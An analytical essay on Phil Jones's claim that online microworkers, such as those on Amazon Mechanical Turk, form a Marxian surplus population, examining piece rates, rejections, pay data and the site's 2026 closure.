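# Phil Jones on microworkers as a surplus population

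## What does Phil Jones claim, and what is a surplus population?

Phil Jones, a British researcher, wrote *Work Without the Worker* (Verso, 2021), a book about people who earn money through tiny online tasks, such as labelling photographs for machine learning systems. Jones argues that this microwork absorbs people who have been shut out of stable employment, and that its growth is a sign that the world economy has too little work, not that it has found a new source of it. Jones draws on Karl Marx's idea of a relative surplus population, meaning workers beyond the number that capital currently needs to employ.

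When the book appeared, Jones was a doctoral researcher at the University of Sussex and an affiliate of Autonomy, a British think tank that studies work, according to the author note at the bookseller Green Bean Books. Autonomy's *Our team* now lists Jones as a senior researcher with a Sussex PhD and expertise in precarious work, clickwork and crowdwork. The book combines political economy with studies of work today and some speculation about where capitalism is heading. Autonomy credits Jones with no other publication, and the blog posts in London Review of Books' *Phil Jones* stop in June 2021, so neither list has anything on microwork from 2022 or later. One of those posts, from September 2020, observed that people had only recently come to see unemployment as a disease of the individual rather than of society. In the book, Jones likewise looks for the cause of bad online work in the economy.

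### One task on Mechanical Turk

Microwork consists of short online tasks that take from a few seconds to about an hour and are each paid separately. Jones's main example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that Amazon opened in late 2005. Kauffman (2026), a former worker there, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people once had accounts. Amazon permanently closed the site on 30 September 2026 (Amazon, *FAQs*, 2026).

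Suppose a company had 10,000 photographs of cars and wanted to know the colour of each car. The company, which Amazon called the requester, split the job into 10,000 tasks, each with one photograph and one question. It set a reward for each answer and chose how many people should answer the same question, since several answers help to expose mistakes. It could also restrict the tasks to workers in certain places or with a good record. When a worker in the marketplace accepted a task, this created an assignment that belonged to that worker alone, and the worker had to send in the answer before a deadline. The requester then had 30 days to approve or reject the answer, after which the system approved it automatically. The worker was paid once the answer was approved. Amazon's guide for requesters advertised the process as fast because hundreds of workers could work on one project at the same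 time.

Amazon charged the requester 20 per cent on top of the reward. At five cents an answer, the car job would have cost $500 in rewards and $100 in fees. The fee doubled to 40 per cent if the requester wanted ten or more answers to each question, and it was never less than one cent an answer, according to Amazon's *Pricing*. In *The Mechanical Turk*, an extract from the book, Jones (2021) writes that the platform took a 20 per cent cut of each transaction. That is slightly off, because Amazon's share of the total was normally a sixth. But the one-cent minimum made very small tasks a better deal for Amazon than Jones's figure suggests. Jones quotes Jeff Bezos saying at the launch that a client might pay a penny to learn whether a photo contains a human. Under the final price list, Amazon's fee for that answer would also have been a penny.

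### From a one-minute job to a shortage of jobs

The relationship between requester and worker ended once the requester approved the answer. Jones writes that microworkers "vacillate between states of employment and unemployment" and may serve many companies in a single day. The World Bank and other institutions had presented microwork as a rescue for poor countries where most people earn their living in the informal sector, meaning work outside labour law, social insurance and formal contracts. Jones argues instead that the slow growth and falling demand for labour that swelled the informal sectors of India, Venezuela and Kenya also drove workers to microwork sites.

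In the extract, Jones supports this mainly with timing and scale. The number of microworkers rose steeply after the financial crash of 2008, to an estimated 20 million worldwide, and surveys suggested that as much as 5 per cent of working-age people in the UK used such sites at least once a week. Jones suspects that the total is much higher, since Clickworker alone claims more than 2 million users and its competitor Appen more than a million. These figures are weak evidence for a higher total, because one person can register with several sites and never return to any of them. The timing is suggestive at best, because internet access and demand for training data grew over the same years, and either could have raised the numbers without any shortage of jobs.

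Testimony from workers supports part of Jones's claim, that ordinary employment has shut some of them out. Kauffman came to Mechanical Turk in 2015 after a life-altering illness, needed to work from home when few employers allowed it, and relied on the site as a full-time job. To the suggestion that workers simply chose low pay, Kauffman answers, "I had no meaningful choice." But illness and the rarity of remote jobs kept Kauffman out of ordinary employment, and neither shows that the economy as a whole offered too little work. To get from many such cases to a general shortage of jobs, Jones needs a theory of why capitalism would keep producing more workers than it hires.

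### Marx's mechanism

In chapter 25 of *Capital*, volume 1, Marx starts by dividing capital into two parts. Constant capital is the money invested in means of production, such as machines and raw materials, and variable capital is the money spent on wages. Marx calls the ratio between them the composition of capital. When the ratio changes because each worker handles more machinery and material, he calls this a change in the "organic" composition.

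If the ratio holds steady, workers do fairly well, because the wage fund grows in proportion to capital. Employers may then run short of workers, and wages rise. Marx admits that this happens and cites English employers' complaints about it throughout the fifteenth century and in the first half of the eighteenth. But the improvement is limited, because once wages reduce profit enough, owners invest less, demand for labour weakens and wages fall back. Marx calls the rate of accumulation the independent variable and the rate of wages the dependent one.

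The surplus population comes from the other case, in which the ratio shifts. Firms raise the productivity of labour, each worker sets more machinery and material in motion, and a growing share of capital goes on those things. Take a capital of 1,000 that later doubles:

| Total capital | Machines and materials : wages | Spent on wages | Jobs, at a wage of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50:50 | 500 | 50 |
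| 2,000 | 50:50 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 70:30 | 600 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 80:20 | 400 | 40 |

If capital doubles and the split stays the same, jobs double too. If the split shifts to 70:30, jobs grow by only a fifth, and at 80:20 ten of the original fifty workers lose their jobs. In general, if *K* is total capital and *s* is the share spent on wages, the wage bill is *sK*, which shrinks whenever *s* falls by a larger factor than *K* grows. When capital doubles from a 50:50 start, the wage bill falls below its original level once the split passes 75:25.

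The 70:30 row best shows what "relative" means. Employers there have hired ten more people than before, but if the number of people who need a wage has meanwhile risen from 50 to 75, fifteen of them are now surplus, even though the economy and employment are growing. *Endnotes*, a collectively written communist theory journal, stresses the contrast with Thomas Malthus, the English economist who feared that population would outrun the food supply. Marx's surplus workers are too many only for the jobs that capital offers. Moraitis, in *Secular Immiseration*, calls the gap a "growing asynchrony" between the expansion of capital and the demand for labour. These surplus workers are useful to employers even while idle because their presence holds down everyone else's wages, which is why Marx also calls them an industrial reserve army.

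This arithmetic does not make a surplus inevitable. At 60:40 the doubled capital would spend 800 on wages and employ 80 people, more than enough for the 75 who want work. Whether a surplus appears depends on how fast capital grows, how much labour is saved and how many people are looking for a wage. Marx expected labour-saving to outweigh the growth of capital, and Endnotes reconstructs the reason under the name "technological ratcheting". New industries begin with the most productive methods that older industries have developed, so each wave of them raises the demand for labour less than the last. For much of the twentieth century this forecast looked plainly wrong. Endnotes concedes that factories making cars and household appliances took on enormous numbers of people and that living standards rose, but then asks whether Marx was mistaken only about the date.

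### Surplus workers who work

Marx's "surplus population" is a much wider category than the unemployed. The fourth section of the chapter, *Different Forms of the Relative surplus population*, includes every labourer while they are "only partially employed or wholly unemployed", and names three lasting forms: floating, latent and stagnant.

The floating form occurs in industrial centres, where firms lay workers off and rehire them as production changes. Total employment there may still grow, but more slowly than output. The blog commentary *Capital I, Chapter 25* (2013) adds Marx's example of boys who worked in machine industry and were dismissed when they grew up, many of whom emigrated. The latent form consists of rural people for whom capitalist farming has less and less work, and who will move to the towns as soon as there is an opening.

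People in the stagnant form do have work. In a passage that Endnotes quotes, Marx writes that they belong to the active labour market, "but with extremely irregular employment", and have "a maximum of working time and a minimum of wages". His chief example was domestic industry, in which people made goods at home for an outside employer. Endnotes thinks the same description fits today's global informal economy.

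Microworkers fit it too, and better than they fit the other forms. They mostly work at home, for clients they never meet, with no promise of another task. Jones cites a survey by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, in which 36 per cent of microworkers regularly worked seven days a week, and reports an average wage on Mechanical Turk of under $2 an hour. Under Marx's definition, a person can label images every day and still be surplus. The definition fits less well for another group Jones describes, people in rich countries who use the sites to supplement a stagnant wage with some extra hours of work. They count as "partially employed" if their main job gives them too few hours. If they have a full-time job and want extra money, the definition barely applies to them.

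### Davis, Denning and Endnotes

Jones calls these people "surplus humanity", a phrase the extract credits to the American writer Mike Davis. In *Planet of Slums*, a 2004 article in the *New Left Review*, Davis used a United Nations report on slums to describe cities in Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia that kept growing while their economies created hardly any regular jobs. The report counted at least 921 million slum-dwellers in 2001. In Zimbabwe in the early 1990s, the formal sector added about 10,000 jobs a year while the urban workforce grew by more than 300,000. Davis calls most informal workers the "active" unemployed, who hawk, clean, carry and scavenge because the alternative is starvation. There are close to a billion of them. Davis denies that they are a reserve army in the nineteenth-century sense, because the world system has expelled their labour and nobody is going to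 call them up.

Davis goes further than Marx, whose floating workers at least expect to return to work. He also gives a different cause, explicitly preferring a political explanation (the debt crisis of the late 1970s and the austerity that the International Monetary Fund then imposed) to any "iron law of advancing technology". His account does not fit microwork easily. He accepts that some informal workers labour out of sight for the formal economy, in the subcontracting chains of companies such as Walmart, but treats them as the lesser part of the informal workforce. Microworkers belong to that part, since the clients in Jones's account include Google, Facebook and Twitter. Jones reconciles the two by saying that the platforms "sporadically" bring in people from outside "the economy proper", for a minute at a time. That is a reasonable extension of Davis, though people whom Google hires,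 even for a minute at a time, have hardly been expelled from the world system. Davis may also have softened his position. Kieran Allen, reviewing the later book of the same title, found it more cautious than the article about separating informal workers from the classic working class.

Michael Denning, an American cultural historian, objects that such accounts treat the wage-earner as normal and define everyone else by what they lack. The unemployed lack a job, and the informal sector lacks form. Denning begins with dispossession. People lose land, tools and any other way to live without money, and from then on they depend on the market whether or not anyone offers them a job. Denning calls this condition wageless life and argues that it comes before wage labour both historically and logically. It includes people who have never been offered a job, as the Decolonial Centre's *Surplus Populations*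 notes in summarising the argument.

Denning's starting point helps explain how microworkers can be busy all day and still count as jobless. One of Denning's examples is the Self-Employed Women's Association, a union that began in 1972 in the Indian mill town of Ahmedabad and brought together street vendors, head loaders and women who stitched quilt covers at home. The registrar of trade unions at first refused to recognise it, arguing that women without an employer were not workers. Jones describes much the same effect in microwork, where sites class people as freelancers or independent contractors, so they do the work without the rights of workers. Denning is also wary of labels such as "superfluous life", because they encourage readers to believe that some people really are disposable, when it is only that states and markets treat them as disposable. This warning partly applies to the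 Decolonial Centre's description of surplus populations as "human detritus", and perhaps to the term "surplus humanity" too.

Endnotes uses Marx's mechanism to try to explain why the surplus now lasts. There is too much capital for the profitable investments available, so profit rates fall and output grows slowly. Productivity meanwhile keeps rising, and any industry whose output grows more slowly than its productivity sheds workers. Earlier in the twentieth century, new factories employed these workers. But Endnotes points out that even in China, during the boom years from 1980 to 2006, manufacturing employed a steady 14 to 16 per cent of the labour force, compared with 31 to 35 per cent in Germany and the UK in the middle of the twentieth century. Displaced workers go into services instead, where productivity rises slowly and the surest way to increase sales is to lower wages. Many service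 jobs exist only because the worker earns a fraction of what the customer earns. Labelling at a penny a label looks like a job of this kind, although Endnotes was writing about deliveries and house-cleaning. The economic historian Aaron Benanav seems to take a similar view of weak demand for labour, judging by the title of an interview with him (Benanav and Finn, 2023). *Automation Isn't the Cause of Unemployment* adds, in its full title, that capitalism "just can't generate enough jobs".

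Davis and Endnotes therefore disagree about what causes the surplus, and this affects what policy could do about it. Different policies might shrink a surplus created by debt and austerity, but they would at most slow its growth if it follows from how capital grows. Jones takes the vocabulary from Davis, but the causes he lists (sluggish growth, declining labour demand, and proletarianization, the process that leaves people dependent on wages) are much closer to Endnotes. The extract doesn't name Endnotes, Denning or Benanav. Benanav, however, describes the book's subjects in similar terms, as "the world's surplus workers", in an endorsement printed by Penguin Random House.

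Endnotes and Davis also disagree about who the surplus people are. Endnotes refuses to identify them with any one group, and warns against using the slum-dweller as the stock example. In its view, surplus people may have full-time jobs at terrible pay and may produce profit for somebody. Jones needs this looser definition because microworkers produce something that large companies want to buy. But the looser the category, the less we learn about a particular worker by placing them in it, and Endnotes itself reckons that a substantial part of the British working class is surplus in one sense or another. Cowan, Campbell and Kalb (2023), in *Theorizing peripheral labor*, would stop treating such labour as surplus at all, because they regard it as an integral, if often hidden, part of how capital extracts value.

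## How do small tasks and piece rates keep microworkers insecure?

Much of microwork's insecurity comes from the way platforms divide the work and pay for it, though a shortage of jobs may explain why people accept it. Jones calls the result "subemployment", a zone between having a job and having none. Jones told Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, that many jobs created in recent years are hardly better than joblessness.

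### Forty workers in place of one translator

Jones's example is translation. A company that once needed a professional translator, with labour rights, a minimum wage and access to a union, can now split the text among forty workers who have none of these, and hire and dismiss them all within an hour. Each worker also has less bargaining power over pay than a single translator, who could leave the client with half a document by walking out. If one of the forty walks out, only a few sentences are missing, and somebody else translates them for the same few cents.

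Forty is probably a round number chosen for illustration. Transcription, another old occupation, provides better evidence. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used a browser plug-in that workers chose to install to record 2,676 people doing 3.8 million tasks. Median pay was $1.13 an hour for transcribing images and $10.30 for evaluating videos. Berg, Furrer and colleagues (2018), in *Digital labour platforms and the future of work*, a survey of five platforms for the International Labour Organization, also warn that breaking up jobs such as translation removes the skill from them. But the most common tasks in their survey were answering questionnaires and taking part in experiments, which 65 per cent of workers did, followed by "content access", such as watching or liking a video. Nobody did either for a living before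 the platforms existed, so Jones's account of lost occupations covers only part of microwork.

Small tasks also make it easy to hide what the work is for. Jones gives the example of Project Maven, for which the Pentagon hired Google to build software that could sort thousands of hours of drone video and help the military identify targets. To teach the software to tell buildings, humans and vehicles apart, Google got labelled examples through Figure Eight, a platform that later became part of Appen. Workers picked out objects in images from the footage, which probably looked like ordinary pictures of a town, without knowing who the client was or that the purpose was military. In 2017, Berg and colleagues surveyed workers on the same platform, then called CrowdFlower, and found that they earned a median of $1.11 an hour.

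In another of Jones's cases, sociologists interviewed people who had marked roads and tracks in photographs and noted whether the ground was sand, pebbles or tarmac. The workers called the task "motocross", and some thought it was for a video game and others for a census of racetracks, but they were labelling data for self-driving cars. Jones contrasts microworkers with a tailor in Bangladesh, who knows the product is a shirt but may not know which company will sell it.

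The sociologists noticed that requesters differed widely in how much they explained, so at least some of the workers' ignorance is the requester's choice. Even a five-second task could begin with one line about its purpose. Without that line, workers cannot refuse military work on principle, and they have little idea what their labels are worth to the requester or whether the requester will want more next month.

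### What the price of a piece leaves out

In chapter 21 of *Capital Volume One*, Marx treats piece wages as time wages in another form. In his example, a worker who makes 24 pieces in a twelve-hour day at 1½ pence each earns 3 shillings. If productivity doubles and the worker makes 48 pieces, the employer halves the rate to ¾ of a penny, and the worker still earns 3 shillings a day. The employer works out the rate from how many pieces an average worker makes in an hour, even though it looks like the price of a product.

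A worker's pay therefore depends heavily on who decides how long a piece takes. Marx reports that large London tailoring workshops counted a waistcoat as an hour or half an hour of work, at sixpence an hour. When fashions changed, masters and workers fought over how much time the new garment should count for. On Mechanical Turk, the requester simply stated a time. Jones describes a task advertised at a dollar for fifteen minutes that takes closer to thirty. A worker who discovers this after fifteen minutes gets nothing if they stop. If they continue, they earn a dollar for the remaining fifteen minutes, which is the advertised rate, so it makes sense to finish even though the whole task pays half that rate.

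Marx also thought that piece wages made much supervision unnecessary, since employers could refuse to pay in full for poor work and workers had their own reasons to work fast. This allowed employers to send work out to people's homes. It also made it cheap to hire too many people. Marx quotes a writer on the printers of Brussels who had seen workshops recruit more hands than they needed, because "any loss of time will be charged against the unemployed". Platforms can do the same on a far larger scale. According to *Big Tech’s Algorithms Are Built With Invisible Labor*, Jacobin's review of Jones's book, platforms encourage more people to sign up than the available tasks can support, which keeps productivity up and pay down. Unlike an employer who pays by the hour, a platform pays nothing for the time people spend refreshing a list of tasks.

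Piece work also has its attractions. Many of the people Berg and colleagues surveyed liked being able to choose their hours and work from home. Marx conceded that piece work gave workers a sense of liberty and self-control, but he thought the same freedom made them compete with each other, so that some earned more than the average while the average fell.

In an interview with DigiLabour, a Brazilian site about platform work, Jones said that workers spend more time looking for paid work than doing it. Berg and colleagues found much less unpaid time, about 20 minutes for every paid hour. In a later UK survey by Jones and Muldoon (2022), almost 30 per cent of microworkers spent at least half an hour on unpaid activities per paid hour, so most spent less. One survey that supports Jones is by the German union IG Metall, in which most workers on Prolific, a site for academic studies, reported just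 over an hour of searching for each hour of work. But Berg and colleagues found only 14 minutes on Prolific, the lowest of the five platforms in their survey. The two surveys may have measured waiting time differently. Jones's statement is probably true of some workers but not of the typical one.

### From wage to wager

Jones says that microwork moves people "from wage to wager". An employer owes a wage once the work is done, whereas a requester can inspect the finished work before deciding whether to pay. An essay in Roar uses the same image and adds that the possibility of payment tempts workers back for one more task.

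Some requesters give the same task to several people, pay those who agree with the majority and treat the rest as mistaken. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each has a probability *p* of being right, and their mistakes are independent. A worker with the right answer goes unpaid only if both of the others are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)². That is 0.25 per cent for a clear photograph, with *p* at, say, 0.95, and 16 per cent for a blurred one, with *p* at 0.6. So the rule does little harm on easy tasks but can cost careful workers a good deal of pay on hard ones. They lose even more when an ambiguous instruction misleads most people in the same way.

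Jones says workers can do little about a rejection. On Mechanical Turk they could write to the requester, who had 30 days from submission to reverse the decision but did not have to answer. Berg and colleagues quote a large requester who told the researcher Lilly Irani that the time spent looking at an email costs more than the worker's pay. But in October 2017 Amazon changed its terms to say that requesters would not reject work without good cause.

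A later case suggests that this promise was worth little. A requester called AI Insights, with a 99 per cent approval rating, posted more than 75,000 tasks and rejected everything that workers sent in, according to the *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk* by Turkopticon, a workers' group that shares its name with a browser plug-in for reviewing requesters. The group wrote in its *Newsletter 27* (2023) that several Amazon representatives had admitted the rejections were unfair and blamed a coding error. Amazon apparently still declined to undo them, judging by the title of Kauffman's post, *On the AI insights Issue, We're not Able to Make any Retroactive Changes*.

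A rejection can deprive a worker of future tasks as well as the payment for one, because requesters on Mechanical Turk commonly admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 95 per cent. Someone with 1,000 approved tasks who then had 60 rejected at once would drop to 94.3 per cent. They would need 140 more approvals in a row to get back to 95, all from tasks still open to people below the threshold.

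The risk of having work rejected varied widely between platforms. Experienced workers surveyed by Berg and colleagues reported that requesters had rejected an average of 15 per cent of their work on Clickworker and 14 per cent on CrowdFlower, but on Mechanical Turk only 1 per cent among Americans and 2 per cent among Indians. Hara and colleagues, who counted tasks instead of asking workers, found a rejection rate of 0.6 per cent on Mechanical Turk, though they knew the outcome of fewer than a third of the tasks. Jones lists both Mechanical Turk and Clickworker among the sites with the most wage theft, but on these figures they belong at opposite ends of the range. Not every rejection is theft, since 44 per cent of Berg and colleagues' respondents thought that all or most of their rejections were justified.

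On Mechanical Turk, then, a worker who finished a task could be fairly sure of the money, and the uncertainty was mostly about time. Hara and colleagues point out that fear of rejection may have helped to keep the rejection rate low, because workers could give up on tasks that looked risky. Abandoned tasks made up 13 per cent of the total but took nearly a third of the recorded hours, all unpaid. It is unclear how much of that time was spent working. The median abandoned task lasted 28 seconds and the mean more than six minutes, so a small number of tasks left open for a long time may account for most of the hours.

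### Workers hidden from each other

Jones argues that microworkers often can't tell which company is at the top of the chain of intermediaries, which makes it hard to defend themselves against that company or even complain about it. A worker may believe the client is a site called YSense, when YSense is only an agent for Appen, which is hosting tasks for Google. Other intermediaries, called vendor management systems, recruit and supply workers for the larger platforms. Google used one for the people who rated its search results, and big clients also use nondisclosure agreements. Marx had already described middlemen who gained only the difference between what the capitalist paid and what they let the worker have, and he noted that people in England called this the "sweating system".

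The platforms also keep workers apart by giving them no way to message each other and no profiles to look up. Jones thinks this is partly to stop them organising and partly to protect secret projects, which thousands of workers might expose if they could talk to each other. These motives are plausible, but Jones mostly infers them from how the sites work. A third motive, which Jones takes from Irani's research, has firmer support. Start-ups get better terms from investors who see them as technology companies rather than labour companies, so they have a financial reason to keep the labour out of sight.

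Workers have partly overcome this. Those on Mechanical Turk ran several forums, and the Turkopticon plug-in let them warn each other about bad requesters. Still, 58 per cent of the workers in Berg and colleagues' survey knew of no online group where they could get advice, and only 5 per cent had discussed their microwork with a union.

Jones and Muldoon want the law to require a messaging system on every microwork site. They also propose "finders' fees" for time spent looking for tasks, and payment for the tests that workers take before some tasks. If such rules worked, a government could remove part of the insecurity without creating jobs, so that part does not depend on a surplus of workers. But workers with no better option have little power to demand these rules.

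### A dollar for fifteen minutes

The losses multiply. Say a task pays *r* dollars and takes *t* minutes, the worker spends *u* unpaid hours searching for every hour on tasks, and requesters refuse to pay for a share *q* of the work. Hourly earnings are then (60*r* / *t*) × (1 − *q*) / (1 + *u*). For Jones's one-dollar task, this gives:

| What happens | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|
| The task takes 15 minutes, as advertised | $4.00 |
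| It takes 30 minutes | $2.00 |
| The worker also searches for half an hour per hour on tasks | $1.33 |
| Requesters also refuse to pay for 15 per cent of tasks | $1.13 |

This is only an illustration, since the figures come from different platforms and countries. The price and the overrun come from Jones's description of Mechanical Turk, the half-hour comes from the UK survey, and the 15 per cent is the average rejection rate on Clickworker. With a rejection rate of 1 per cent, as among Americans on Mechanical Turk, the last figure would be $1.32. The last step may also count some losses twice, because surveys of unpaid time can already include rejected work, as Berg and colleagues' does. Of the factors included here, the misleading time estimate lowers pay the most.

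Most of the evidence on actual earnings is now old. Hara and colleagues collected their data between September 2014 and January 2017, on a site that no longer exists. Their study is almost certainly the source of Jones's "average" wage of under $2 an hour. If so, the figure is a median. Half of the workers earned less than $1.77 an hour, while the mean was $3.13. Both figures give equal weight to every worker, including many who barely used the site. The median worker worked about six hours in total and earned $11.90.

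Jones's figure is fair for the typical worker in the data but rather low as an average. Dividing total earnings by total hours gives about $2.60 an hour when overlapping time is counted only once. The lower result of $1.78, which seems to support Jones's "average", counts the same minutes more than once when a worker had several tasks open.

Pay also differs between countries. In Berg and colleagues' 2017 survey, the median American on Mechanical Turk earned $5.63 an hour, including unpaid time, and the median Indian $1.67. After adjusting for the cost of living, the two were almost equal. The American figure is more than three times the median in Hara and colleagues' data, perhaps because the survey relied on memory and reached more committed workers, who spent an average of 33 hours a week on the site. Even so, 64 per cent of the Americans earned less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.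 Five years later, Jones and Muldoon found that 95 per cent of UK microworkers earned less than the minimum wage from this work, and almost two in three earned less than £4 an hour. Their sample was 1,189 workers, according to the University of Exeter.

Piece rates alone do not explain pay this low. More than a quarter of the requesters in Hara and colleagues' data paid above $7.25 per hour of work on completed tasks, and the average requester paid $11.58. But low-paying requesters posted far more of the work, and one requester accounted for 405,709 tasks.

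## Why does Jones think microwork is a lasting feature and not a passing stage?

Low-paying requesters can get their tasks done only while enough people are willing to do them. Jones expects enough people to remain willing, because better jobs are scarce for reasons that date back to the 1970s and still apply.

### From overcapacity to subemployment

Jones set out these causes in the interview with Jacobin. Manufacturers were producing more than they could sell, and competition forced them to cut costs. Many moved production to places with lower wages, which left fewer factory jobs in countries such as the United States and the UK. The workers who lost those jobs went into services, where Jones says jobs and productivity grow much more slowly. Meanwhile, the world's supply of workers grew as communist and colonised countries opened their labour markets. The World Bank and the International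 Monetary Fund also pushed poor countries into structural adjustment, which made loans conditional on policies such as deregulation and cuts in public spending. People who lost their livelihoods in public services or farming ended up in the informal sector.

Jones credits the account of weak demand for labour to Benanav's book *Automation and the Future of Work*, but some steps in Jones's short version are wrong. Outsourcing only moves factory jobs from one country to another, so a worldwide shortage of jobs has to come from overcapacity and the growing number of workers. Jones is also wrong that jobs grow more slowly in services, since services in the United States and the UK have added jobs for decades while factories have lost them.

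The conclusion still holds despite this mistake. Employment grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of productivity. If factory output grows by 2 per cent a year and productivity by 3, factory employment falls by about 1 per cent. If service output also grows by 2 per cent but productivity by only 1, service employment rises by about 1 per cent. Services can therefore take in the displaced workers, though at low wages, for the reason Endnotes gives. We should then expect the downward pressure on wages, too few hours and unstable work that Jones describes, not the "apocalyptic levels of unemployment" that some writers on automation predict.

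World figures fit this fairly well. The International Labour Organization puts unemployment at about 5 per cent, while around two billion people, a little under three in five workers, are in informal employment. But the informal share has changed little in the past decade, and the number of informal workers has grown mostly because the workforce has. The figures are therefore better evidence that the surplus is large and persistent than that it is growing.

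Online work has grown. *Platform Power and the Future of Work* (Shohbit S, 2025) cites a count of 193 digital labour platforms in 2010 and more than 1,070 in 2023. It also cites a World Bank estimate that online platforms may engage up to 435 million people. That is an upper estimate and covers much more than microtasks, so comparing it with Jones's figure of 20 million microworkers can't show how fast microwork has grown.

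### Microwork as a step to something better

The World Bank was more hopeful. It backed M2Work, a project to bring microwork to people with mobile phones, and the labelling company Sama campaigned under the slogan "give work, not aid". This is impact sourcing, the practice of contracting work to poor or displaced people with the stated aim of reducing poverty. Its supporters accept that the first tasks are simple and badly paid, but expect people to gain experience and move on.

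The pattern of trade partly supports them. According to Shohbit S, more than three quarters of the demand for online work comes from high-income countries, while India, Pakistan and Bangladesh supply more than half of the labour. A worker in Dhaka can work for a client in California without a visa, and pay that is low by Californian standards may still be higher than what local work offers.

Refugees may gain more than most from working for foreign clients. *Human-led AI opens tech jobs for refugees* (2026), an article from the news site SciDev.Net, cites Giselle Gonzales of EqualReach, which connects refugee teams with clients abroad. She points out that refugees often move to a country about as poor as their own, where they compete with local people for jobs. Working for a foreign client avoids that competition. The article also describes Susan Achiech, who was born in Kenya's Kakuma refugee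 camp. She trained with a non-profit, got remote coding work through a social enterprise called Na'amal, and now runs a gaming company in Canada while working as an insurance adviser.

That is the path the development view promises, though the step up was coding rather than labelling pictures, and we can't tell from one success how many others tried. Na'amal's chief executive, Lorraine Charles, says that digital training for refugees has expanded rapidly but that access to paid work "has not kept pace". If the main obstacle were a lack of skills, more training should have helped more. A shortage of jobs would explain the gap, but so would employers' reluctance to hire refugees.

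Jones argues that microwork schemes find recruits because the recruits have nowhere else to go. Jones told DigiLabour that companies advertise the schemes as opportunities for refugees, when the real opportunity is for the technology companies that use them. Jones says microwork is "not the phoenix of the South". Some of the schemes seem to have sent refugees to Mechanical Turk, but Jones cautions that recent information is scarce, partly because the companies have stopped publishing impact reports.

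Desperation helps explain why the work pays so little, but a scheme that recruits desperate people may still leave them better off. This depends on what they would otherwise have earned and whether they later find something better. Jones's theory predicts that most will not, because there are too few better jobs. It would count against the theory if large numbers of them did.

### Grave work

Microwork could also end if machines took it over, and Jones agrees that they will take over a good deal of it. In the chapter "Grave Work", Jones argues that the implicit role of microworkers is to erase their own jobs and those of other people. Their labels help build chatbots that replace fast-food workers and delivery robots that displace couriers, and the algorithms they check make supervisors unnecessary, so microworkers add to the surplus population they belong to. Jones writes that Google and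 Facebook have been clear that content moderators, who remove banned material from their sites, are ultimately there to automate that work.

Jones's main example is Amazon. Amazon's commission on Mechanical Turk was tiny compared with its other revenue, and Jones concludes that the site's "real purpose" was to supply data to Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing business. The evidence is a sentence in Amazon's *Participation Agreement* that allowed the company to keep task content and finished work and use them "to improve the Site and other machine learning related products". A short translation job, for instance, could help train Amazon Translate.

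The clause does permit that, and Amazon needed some such permission because the same agreement gave requesters ownership of the finished work. But Jones reads more into the clause than it contains. Jones writes that every task sent Amazon precise data about how the worker completed it, including how quickly, and suggests that Amazon could use this data to monitor its warehouse staff. The clause covers what requesters uploaded and what they got back. A separate sentence let Amazon track how people performed tasks, but in connection with ratings and feedback on the site. Neither sentence shows what Amazon did with the data, or that it ran the site to collect it. In the Jacobin interview, Jones says only that it was "more likely" that Amazon opened the site to the public for the data than for the commission.

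Jones describes closer surveillance in China, where companies put jobless workers into labelling offices in small towns and villages and record their gaze, their keystrokes and the time they take. This example better supports Jones's point about watching workers. But these workers have managers and colleagues around them, so their situation is quite unlike that of someone working alone on Mechanical Turk.

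### Which part is supposed to last?

If microworkers are labelling their way out of a job, it may seem odd to call microwork a lasting feature. Jones's argument combines three claims that could turn out differently:

- particular tasks disappear once machines can do them;
- people without steady work remain available for whatever comes next;
- companies organise more and more work in the way they have organised microwork.

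Jones tentatively suggests that this way of organising work could spread. He sees microwork's methods as "perhaps" early experiments in organising many kinds of subemployment, and thinks they may point to a world in which most work in some way feeds machine learning systems.

Jones also holds that machines spread only where they are cheaper than workers. This seems to conflict with grave work, since a large surplus of cheap workers should slow automation down. Suppose someone labels 200 photographs an hour for $2, or one cent each. A model that costs two cents a photograph won't replace them, so low pay protects the job. If the model's cost falls to a tenth of a cent, the worker would have to accept 20 cents an hour to compete, and hardly anyone can live on that, however few jobs there are. Cheap labour can therefore delay the automation of a task but can't prevent it once the machine is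 cheap enough, so the surplus population may outlast microwork.

Microwork can last only if new tasks replace the old ones. The French sociologist Antonio Casilli gives a reason to expect this. His *Review of My Book “Waiting for Robots” in the MIT Technology Review* reproduces Bryan Gardiner's account of the book, which argues that human input remains crucial to automation however sophisticated it becomes. In Casilli's view, automation breaks work into smaller and more meaningless tasks instead of ending it, so that "humans steal the jobs of robots". Machines need people to train and supervise them, and some supposedly automatic products rely on people pretending to be machines.

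Casilli's argument is about the demand for human work, whereas Jones's is mostly about the supply of people who need it. Jones would like both to be true, but they are independent. Companies might need human labels even in a world with plenty of good jobs, and would then have to pay properly for them. A continuing need for human input also doesn't guarantee anyone an income. Casilli gives the example of Google's reCAPTCHA, the test that asks people to prove they are not robots, which has collected millions of hours of unpaid labelling. Jones imagines a similar future, in which platforms employ hardly anyone and people feed data to machines through their daily activities.

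### The end of Mechanical Turk

In July 2026 Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would stop taking new customers and that existing users would not be affected. On 25 August, news broke that the whole site would close. Kauffman writes that only a fraction of users saw a banner about it, that most workers heard the news from each other, and that Amazon's email came two days later, about a month before the site closed. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), tasks nobody had submitted by 30 September expired. Amazon also removed Mechanical Turk workers as an option in two of its other services for labelling and human review.

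Amazon's closure of Mechanical Turk does not prove that automation has ended microwork. Models can now do many of the tasks for which Amazon built the site, but TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that Amazon gave no specific reason for the closure. Competition clearly played some part. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* reports that Krista Pawloski, an organiser with Turkopticon, described years of decline in which Amazon put less into the site and workers moved to its rivals. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific all now recruit people to train models.

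If Amazon kept the site open for the data, as Jones suggests, the closure presumably means that Amazon no longer finds the data worth the trouble. But Amazon might have closed such a small and shrinking site whatever its purpose.

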